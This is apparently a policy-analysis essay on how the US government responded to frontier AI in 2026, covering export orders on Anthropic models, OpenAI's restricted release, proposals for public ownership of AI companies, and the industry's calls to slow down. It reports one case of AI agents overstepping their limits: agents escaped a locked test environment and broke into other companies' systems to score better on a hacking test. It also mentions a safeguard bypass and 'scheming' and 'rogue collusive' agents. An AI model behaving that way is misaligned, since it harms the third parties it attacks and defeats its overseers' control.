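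Yet the administration had approved Anthropic's 111 partners during the same feud, and Bessent rather than Hegseth led the talks. Some of the distrust was also more recent. According to a Wired story reposted by AI News (2026), a person close to the administration said that Amazon's report and the dispute over SK Telecom together convinced the White House that it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect its best models.

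The fourth explanation is that Mythos and Fable could do things that would alarm any government. This explains the NSA's interest before Amazon's report, but not the rest of the administration's policy, which does not seem to have consistently treated AI as a weapon. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain.

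### Counting Anthropic's warnings

The Financial Times tried to measure how much more Anthropic had warned than its main rival. Its reporters collected official statements, social media posts and articles by each company or its chief executive. They counted words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned", and separately analyzed how positive or negative each company sounded. The results appear in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

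| In 2026 | Anthropic and Amodei | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Listed words per 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Uses of "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| Uses of "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| Uses of "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

Anthropic therefore used such words about eight times as often. The difference in attitude was also clear in April, when an interviewer asked Altman about Mythos and he said it was "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you had built a bomb.

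The counts are a rough measure of warning. "Vulnerability" is an ordinary term for a software flaw, so a company whose new product finds such flaws will use it often. Discussion of regulation also counts toward the total, even if it has nothing to do with catastrophe. The analysis covers what companies said, not what officials heard or believed.

The same analysis also found that Anthropic's use of these words had roughly halved since the same period of 2023, which doesn't fit the analysis's headline. If such language were enough to bring state control, the risk of state control should have been greatest in 2023, when Anthropic used more of it, even though its models were much weaker. Defenders of the argument could reply that officials had little reason to believe the warnings in 2023. But that would mean the evidence had changed since then, and that it mattered more than the amount of warning.

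### OpenAI's release two weeks later

OpenAI's case is the best test of whether warnings were decisive. In late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

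OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it offered the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials gave feedback on each list of names. The Next Web (2026) said the arrangement went further than the June 2 order, which had only set up voluntary reviews.

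OpenAI had not claimed to have built a weapon. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it never produced a complete working attack by itself in tests on two web browsers. It also says that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because of this "Mythos-like" ability, and that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber".

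The six questions show where the two cases differ:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who warned, and on whose behalf? | Anthropic, for the public, humanity and the democracies; then Amazon, in private | OpenAI, much less often |
| Who acted? | The White House, Treasury and Commerce, after a review by the NSA | The White House's cyber and science offices, with Commerce involved |
| Stated reasons | A way around Fable's safeguards | Security concerns about the model's abilities |
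| Scale of state control | A compulsory license for foreign access | A requested limit on customers |
| How long? | 18 days | OpenAI expected a few weeks |
| Without the warnings | Probably some restriction, perhaps later | Probably a similar request |

The models' capability explains this pattern better than anything else does. The government restricted both models, although one company had used about eight times as many words about risk as the other and only one was feuding with the Pentagon. Wiblin had objected in March that a government truly afraid of AI would deal with the whole industry. The pattern answers part of that objection, since by late June the government had at least begun to do so.

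The feud and the recent loss of trust may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request. The difference also has more innocent explanations. OpenAI had been showing officials its plans since before June 12, and its model wasn't on sale yet, so the government could ask for a delay instead of a recall. OpenAI also had good reason to agree after watching Anthropic lose two products overnight.

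The comparison has an important weakness, because the OpenAI request came second. By then officials had spent two months thinking about Mythos, and Anthropic's warnings may have led them to fear any model like it. If so, those warnings were part of the reason for the request to OpenAI. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a company can avoid state control by keeping quiet about danger, but much weaker evidence that warnings had no effect on the industry as a whole.

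### Whether Anthropic asked for this

SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, makes the most detailed case that Anthropic did ask for such an order, comparing the key passage of Amodei's essay with what happened. Gyges argues that Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block models, which it
used, and wanted a third party to assess the risk, which Amazon, a trusted government contractor, did. Cybersecurity was one of the four risks Amodei listed. He also wanted protection against favoritism, and Anthropic could go to court like anyone else. Gyges adds that Anthropic had asked for such powers for years, kept asking after Trump took office, and probably expected them to be used on smaller companies, academics and open-source projects.

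Some of these matches are loose. Amodei proposed that a government agency, or an organization the government had authorized and inspected, test models against set standards. Amazon was an investor and business partner that had found a problem, and there was no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began to draft one afterward. Court protection is also slow. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited weeks for a judge to block the broadest measures, but this order took its models away from customers within hours.

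Anthropic repeated on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A secret letter with a 90-minute deadline did not meet that standard. thezvi compares the critics' logic to saying that someone who complains of a cold house can't object when a neighbor burns it down.

Gyges has a stronger argument about who would hold the power. Amodei asked for safeguards against favoritism but didn't describe them in the essay, and he was asking an administration that had already tried to ruin his company. Gyges, too, thinks the June order was probably partly political. Dwarkesh Patel had given much the same warning about what officials might do with powers designed for AI safety.

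However, "Anthropic asked for it" doesn't fit the timing well as an explanation for the order. The NSA was reportedly pushing for export controls before June 9, and the essay appeared on June 10. Anthropic had made similar requests earlier, and those could still have had some influence. But Congress had not granted the power Amodei wanted, and the government used a 2018 export law instead.

### Control without published rules

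Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who oppose the licensing of AI models, write in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* that no company did more than Anthropic to "whip up a panic" about frontier AI. They still condemn the order, arguing that a few officials with unpublished concerns took away a product that millions of people used, and that the administration was "treating AI like a weapon".

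Chilson and Thierer had earlier objected when Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, called for an agency to license AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. They consider the June order far worse, because companies can plan for a slow approval process but not for a sudden order whose reasons are secret. They also suspect that the order could help Anthropic, since it set a precedent for licensing and made a formal system look moderate. They want Congress to write clear standards and put civilian authorities in charge. Amodei also wants a law with clear limits, but they disagree with him about whether it should require approval before release.

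Their larger worry is that a few people in the executive branch will gain too much control over computing. Thierer saw the June 2 order, talk of government shares in AI companies, and the export controls as parts of one trend. A June 5 presidential memorandum is also part of that trend. It required security agencies to ensure that no company could cut off AI that American forces depend on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems.

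The danger is greater when officials can act informally. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called the measures a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or any appeal, officials can make a request to a company they like and send a legal order to one they don't. Even if officials had good reasons for treating OpenAI and Anthropic differently in June, outsiders could not check those reasons.

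Companies have also been reluctant to resist. OpenAI said that such reviews should not become the "long-term default", but accepted one because it seemed the quickest way to a general release. Each company that agrees makes it harder for the next to refuse. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) wrote in July that the United States was still running what was "essentially a licensing regime" while officially denying it. The administration was reportedly working with AI companies on written but voluntary standards. This looks like an early form of soft nationalization, in which officials influence who gets a model and when, but private companies decide what to train.

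### What would have happened without the warnings

We can't know how 2026 would have gone if Anthropic had warned less about danger, but we can consider a few alternatives. In the first, the company would have released Mythos to everyone and said nothing about danger. Hackers would probably have used it against banks and government networks, and the government would have learned about it from the damage. Officials might have acted later, but they would have been at least as frightened and had less time to prepare.

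Anthropic could instead have told only the government. AI companies did something like this later in the year, when they privately told the NSA about their research on breaking codes, and the agency reportedly asked them to stop.

In the third possibility, Anthropic limits access to Mythos but describes it in the mild language of a product announcement. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6, and the government restricted that model anyway.

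The government's decision to leave GPT-5.5 alone is only limited evidence that the warnings led to the order, because GPT-5.5 was apparently less dangerous than Mythos. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without such warnings, and Anthropic found that it could do everything in Amazon's report. But that report involved only simple tasks. Officials were most worried about the ability to combine flaws into complete attacks without human help, and Anthropic said that no other model did this kind of work as well as Mythos 5.

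The warnings probably drew officials' attention to Mythos sooner, and they gave Sacks a convenient way to defend the order. Without them, Mythos would still have been able to break into important computer systems, the NSA would have understood what it could do, and the export law would have been flexible enough for the government to use.

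## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

By the summer of 2026 American officials could influence who got new AI models, but the government owned no part of the leading companies that made them. Several people wanted to change that. The case for public ownership mostly doesn't rest on warnings of catastrophe, though we would expect it to if such warnings push governments toward a takeover. The danger of AI is prominent in a Senate bill that asks officials to study nationalization and in a journalist's call to seize the companies. The plans that specify a number of shares, from OpenAI and from Senator Bernie Sanders, are mainly about money.

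### A Senate bill that mentions nationalization

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without joining would pay at least $1 million a day. A model wouldn't have to pass the tests to go on sale.

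The program would also have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The stated reason for this clause is danger. The bill defines superintelligence partly by an ability to escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". It also directs testers to look for "scheming behavior", a term from AI safety research. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step".

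This is the clearest sign that safety warnings can lead legislators to consider state ownership. But it doesn't fit the premise that officials recast a threat to humanity as a threat to the nation. The clause is still about protecting humanity, and one purpose of nationalization would be to prevent superintelligence rather than acquire it.

The senators gave more ordinary reasons in public. Capitol Releases quotes Hawley on national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal on companies that rush unsafe products to market. Biometric Update wrote that the nationalization clause might be the most controversial in the bill, and reported that both men saw planning for extreme scenarios as a strength. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the bill went to the Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

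### Trump's interest in shares

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said of the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

The idea of giving the government a stake came from the industry. Sam Altman first raised it with Trump in 2025, according to TechSpot (2026). By July OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), which would make the stake worth about $43 billion. OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give up a similar share, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the shares might go into investment accounts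 for American households. Executives at Microsoft and Meta reacted coldly, according to *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. Anthropic was reportedly not in the talks, though it had itself proposed public wealth funds.

Trump's stated aim was to make Americans richer, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) described his motive as "a dealmaker's eye for profit". His own supporters also put pressure on him because they worried about jobs and about a few technologists having too much power. Concern about losing control of AI doesn't seem to have been one of his reasons.

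The precedent was the 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, worth about $10 billion, that Trump negotiated in August 2025. Fortune (2026) points out that he had leverage because Intel was struggling and the government hadn't yet paid the large grants it had promised the company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the government converted grant money from a Biden-era program into shares, so Congress didn't have to approve new spending.

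When OpenAI's offer became public, the company wasn't waiting for a grant, but the White House was still deciding when it could release its most powerful models widely. That gave OpenAI a reason to be generous, though the offer wasn't simply a payment for permission, because Altman had proposed a stake long before then. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump was still considering a stake in late July, when the billionaire Michael Bloomberg published a column against it.

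### Sanders's plan for half of each company

Sanders wants much more than 5%. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Existing owners would keep their shares, but their stake in the company would be halved. The rule would apply separately to each class of stock, so the government would also hold half of any shares that carry extra votes.

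The tax would fall on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work within 90 days. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000.

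A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the shares and put representatives on each company's board to promote workers' welfare, public safety and several other goals, even when doing so reduced profit. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority of shareholder votes, and it would need support from only a few other shareholders to pass its own.

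The main reason for these proposals is fairness. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI companies built their models on books, journalism, songs and computer code without asking or paying the people who made them, so the public should share the wealth. He gives one sentence to the fear that AI smarter than humans could act independently, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". The bill's formal findings are also mostly about wealth, and the only reference to developing AI safely comes in a passage about support from industry leaders.

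Sanders also said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but it isn't clear that his bill would give them that ability. It forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing companies, and a slowdown across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might count as such coordination. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, however, expresses doubt that anyone could enforce the ban, because the government's representatives would pursue the same goals on every board.

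Roll Call (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, BillTrack50 listed Sanders as the bill's only sponsor and showed no action after it went to the Finance Committee.

### Ackerman's case for confiscation

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to take full ownership of AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 30 column for the news site Zeteo, Ackerman (2026) called AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that a few oligarchs should not control. He cited Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also mentioned Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

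Anthropic had drafted a safety bill that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman used the bill against the company, reading it as a request for permission to cause smaller disasters.

Ackerman's argument is weaker evidence that warnings invite a takeover than it may seem. He uses the words of an AI company's own employee, but he isn't sure he believes them. He writes that outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories are building "an extinction machine" or committing ordinary fraud to raise their share prices. He also objects to AI for destroying jobs and making a few men too powerful, which would be reasons to nationalize it even if the extinction warnings were false.

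Ackerman had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. In November 2025, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* argued that if AI was as vital to competition with China as its investors claimed, it was too important to leave in their hands. "We don't have to believe their propaganda to weaponize it against them," Ackerman wrote. The essay relied on the idea of an AI race and on Altman's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb, and didn't mention extinction. The later warnings gave him another argument for a policy he already wanted.

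Ackerman's preferred tool is the Defense Production Act. When readers took his October column for a call to bail out the companies, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it".

Some people who don't believe the gravest warnings would also nationalize AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories if the companies fail financially. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Local or regional public utilities would run the data centers. Schneier and Sanders think the products are too useful to lose, and they dismiss the goal of replacing people with AGI as "fanciful".

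### Thierer's objections and the replies

Adam Thierer argued against all plans for public ownership of AI companies in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), before he condemned the June export order. He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalization, in which he includes equity stakes and profit sharing, although the term usually excludes ownership. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important to leave to competing companies.

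Thierer sees competition as the way people find out which ideas work. He argues that a government that co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and that it would choose for political reasons. He also fears for free speech, since officials would have power over a technology people use to get and share information. He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. The American Action Forum adds that companies might put more effort into pleasing the White House than into improving their products.

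Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This is a good answer to the owners, but it doesn't address Thierer's concern about what officials would do with the companies.

Senator Sanders points to Norway and Alaska, which put oil money into public funds. But those funds mostly hold small shares in many companies and leave the managers alone, while his commission would help run the businesses it owned. Schneier and Nathan Sanders reply more directly, arguing that American government laboratories have a long record of important inventions and that the leading companies waste money by repeatedly training similar models to impress investors. Thierer could answer that nobody knew in advance which of those models would turn out best.

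### Whether the warnings supplied the reasons

Thierer also blames warnings for some of the interest in nationalization. He says that extreme proposals spread after ChatGPT appeared, and again after Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release. The dates only partly support him, because Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Altman's first conversation with Trump and Ackerman's first essay all came in 2025, before Mythos. The warning about Mythos didn't produce such ideas, though it may have brought them to a larger audience.

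| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Trump and OpenAI | Senator Sanders | Ackerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned, and on whose behalf? | AI safety researchers, for humanity | AI executives and critics, for workers | The same people, for workers and the public | AI company staff, for humanity; investors, for the nation |
| Who acted? | Two senators | Trump, after OpenAI's suggestion | One senator | No official |
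| Stated reasons | Superintelligence, security, jobs and civil liberties | Wealth for the public | Sharing wealth, jobs and public influence over AI | Danger, jobs and the power of oligarchs |
| Scale of state control | Mandatory testing, with nationalization as an option to study | A stake of about 5% | A 50% stake with votes and board seats | Full state ownership |
| How long? | Seven years, unless Congress renewed it | As long as the government kept the shares | Permanently | Permanently |
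| Without the warnings? | Probably no nationalization clause | Much the same if executives had only warned of catastrophe less | Probably a similar bill | Probably the same demand |

Predictions about jobs seem to have done more than predictions of extinction to make public ownership popular. Sacks had said much the same about the Sanders bill. Alex Karp of Palantir similarly predicted nationalization if technology companies took white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. An executive who believed this would talk less about unemployment but could keep warning about loss of control.

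### Income without control

The Intel stake gave the government little say in running the company, and a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably give it just as little unless the deal included special rights. The government can also gain some control without a large investment. As a condition of U.S. Steel's merger with Nippon Steel, it took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gave it vetoes over some decisions.

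Even the income is uncertain. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 alone. A company that loses money has no profits to pay out, so the public would gain only if the shares rose in value.

A large stake might make the government less willing to control AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to the companies' profits. If every household got a check from the AI companies, a regulator who delayed a profitable model would be cutting people's payments. The Decoder adds that a government with shares has a reason to rescue companies in trouble. Senator Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could fund them from another source.

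People who worry about catastrophe have reasons to oppose some of these plans. A licensing requirement that lets officials delay a release does more for safety than a share of the proceeds and, unlike a share, doesn't give the government a financial interest in approving the release.

### What a forced purchase would face

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. *Wind of change*, a newsletter article by Better Than Random, estimates that buying half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would cost more than $1 trillion, which the government would have to borrow. Sanders tries to avoid paying compensation by calling his proposed transfer of shares a tax. Courts usually give Congress a lot of freedom over taxes, but a tax that companies must pay in voting shares looks much like a seizure, and the owners would sue. Ackerman admits that he learned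 only from a reader how much France paid the owners of the companies it nationalized in the 1980s.

A president would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during a labor dispute. The next year Congress let the government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that how far the rest of the act reaches depends on exactly what the government asks for. Ackerman concedes that the act may not permit outright nationalization. He suggests using it to set prices just short of confiscation. He also wants Congress to restore the requisition power, which would address the objection about authority but not the one about compensation.

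Employees could also leave. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would put them on civil service pay and let anyone who objected go elsewhere. That might work after a crash, when few private laboratories could offer more. In a boom, the government could end up owning the computers and existing models while the researchers built new models for another employer. The senator's bill would cause a milder version of this problem. Whenever a company paid an engineer in new shares, it would have to give the government an equal number, doubling the stock it gave away for each award.

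The same rule would apply when the company sold shares to raise money. New investors would provide all the cash but get only half of the new stock, and many would presumably refuse or demand a much lower price. Most frontier AI companies still depend on such investors. xAI, for example, spent about three times its revenue in 2025. Anthropic may be an exception, since by May it was on course for its first profitable quarter.

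These obstacles would all shrink if the companies failed. Their shares would be cheap, their employees would have fewer places to go, and private investors would already have left. Both Ackerman's first essay and the proposal from Schneier and Nathan Sanders depend on such a crash. The US government took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in similar circumstances in 2008, when the danger was to the financial system. But if it took over AI companies, it would have to pay for training new models out of the federal research budget, which covers every field of science and which Schneier and Nathan Sanders put at $200 billion.

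## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI, and how governments answered

In the second half of 2026, the people who build frontier AI warned about it more strongly than ever. Employees signed an open letter in July, company leaders called for a slowdown in September, and Dario Amodei proposed new laws in November. They directed most of their requests at the US government, so if warnings lead governments to take control of AI, the effect should be visible in the US response.

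### What the campaign asked for

The campaign followed an accident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which some of its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a test of hacking skill. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

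A week later, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total had reached 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

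The signers wanted the government's help building tools that could slow AI if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask the government to slow AI down. They were particularly concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to "work led by the U.S. government".

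By mid-September Amodei wanted companies to slow down right away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two would be very useful.

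His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's support, since competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.
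3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check that the other side was complying.

In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

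| | July letter | September essay | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the US government should do | Back work on tools for slowing AI | Require evaluators, support coordination among companies, and talk to China | Pass a law with tests, evaluators, speed limits and a power to block training |
| Whose safety the authors invoked | The world's, in OpenAI's statement of support | Society's, but also America's lead in AI | Society's, but also democracies' lead over authoritarian states |

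Most of this is the language of risk, in Corry's sense. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the dangers "very small", and he took his idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But he also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wanted to keep the controls on exports to China. Officials who cared only about the race could find support in both essays, as in his June essay.

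### The White House's answer

President Trump rejected the September call within days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He used this race framing as a reason to leave the companies alone, as members of Congress had done in 2025. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington".

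David Sacks said the fears were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, rather than through an approval process (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would serve its own interests (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

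A fairly good answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and coordinating a slowdown with rivals may break competition law. Anthropic had also taken some steps alone. It had begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), had delayed some of its training.

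The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. But Karpf and Hashim wanted stronger regulation, whereas Sacks wanted less. Congress could write tougher proposals if Anthropic's are too favorable to the company.

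On September 29 Trump gave the companies a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

- controls inside the company on what its models can do and whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
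- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the other three.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord falls just short of the lowest step on the scale of state control, because private auditors rather than the government would examine the models.

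In June, the same administration had taken two of Anthropic's models offline in an afternoon. The simplest explanation is that officials feared a particular model in June, while in September the companies were asking for general rules. But the White House may also have seen little need for a new law when it could already restrict a model by letter or request. So its opposition to regulation doesn't show that it opposed government control of AI.

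The accord also became less voluntary. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company that missed the deadline might face no legal penalty, but it would have to consider how the White House had treated Anthropic in June.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

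In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

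The FTC used its ordinary power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so this isn't securitization in Wæver's sense. The inquiry also has no obvious place on the scale of state control, because a subpoena forces a company to hand over information but doesn't control what it builds or sells. But Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead to changes in how it designs its models. The FTC's interest in safety incidents suggests it was responding to what the models had done. Still, a company that publicly calls its product dangerous gives investigators more statements to compare with its conduct.

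### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
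|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who examines models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
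| Control over development | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |
| Step on the scale of state control | Second step, at the lighter end | Second step, full licensing | Second step, with added power over what companies train |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Most licensing laws control what a company sells, but this one would also let the regulator restrict the computing power and other inputs that go into a model. Hashim and colleagues note that the regulator could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

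Congress had already started drafting AI legislation, so the campaign can't have caused all of this. Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, had published a draft AI bill in early June (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that work, would have required audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It appeared five days before the employees' letter.

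The OpenAI incident seems to have had a more direct effect. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on another proposal, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam cited the incident when he asked for rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Amodei also gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, so some of the apparent connection between the warnings and the bills exists because the incident contributed to both.

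Warnings seem to have influenced Schiff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, an essay from the weekend of Amodei's September proposal, Schiff (2026) wrote that experts and executives were describing serious threats and that "we must heed their call". He said he had heard about the "existential threat to humankind" for years, and he especially liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies. He introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

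This is one of the clearest cases of an official publicly accepting a safety warning and then acting on it. Schiff mentioned national security together with the economy and everyday life, and proposed a civilian regulator, whereas the argument about takeover predicts that officials will replace concern for humanity with concern for the nation. He also cited "rogue collusive AI agents", so he was responding to events as well as to what the executives said.

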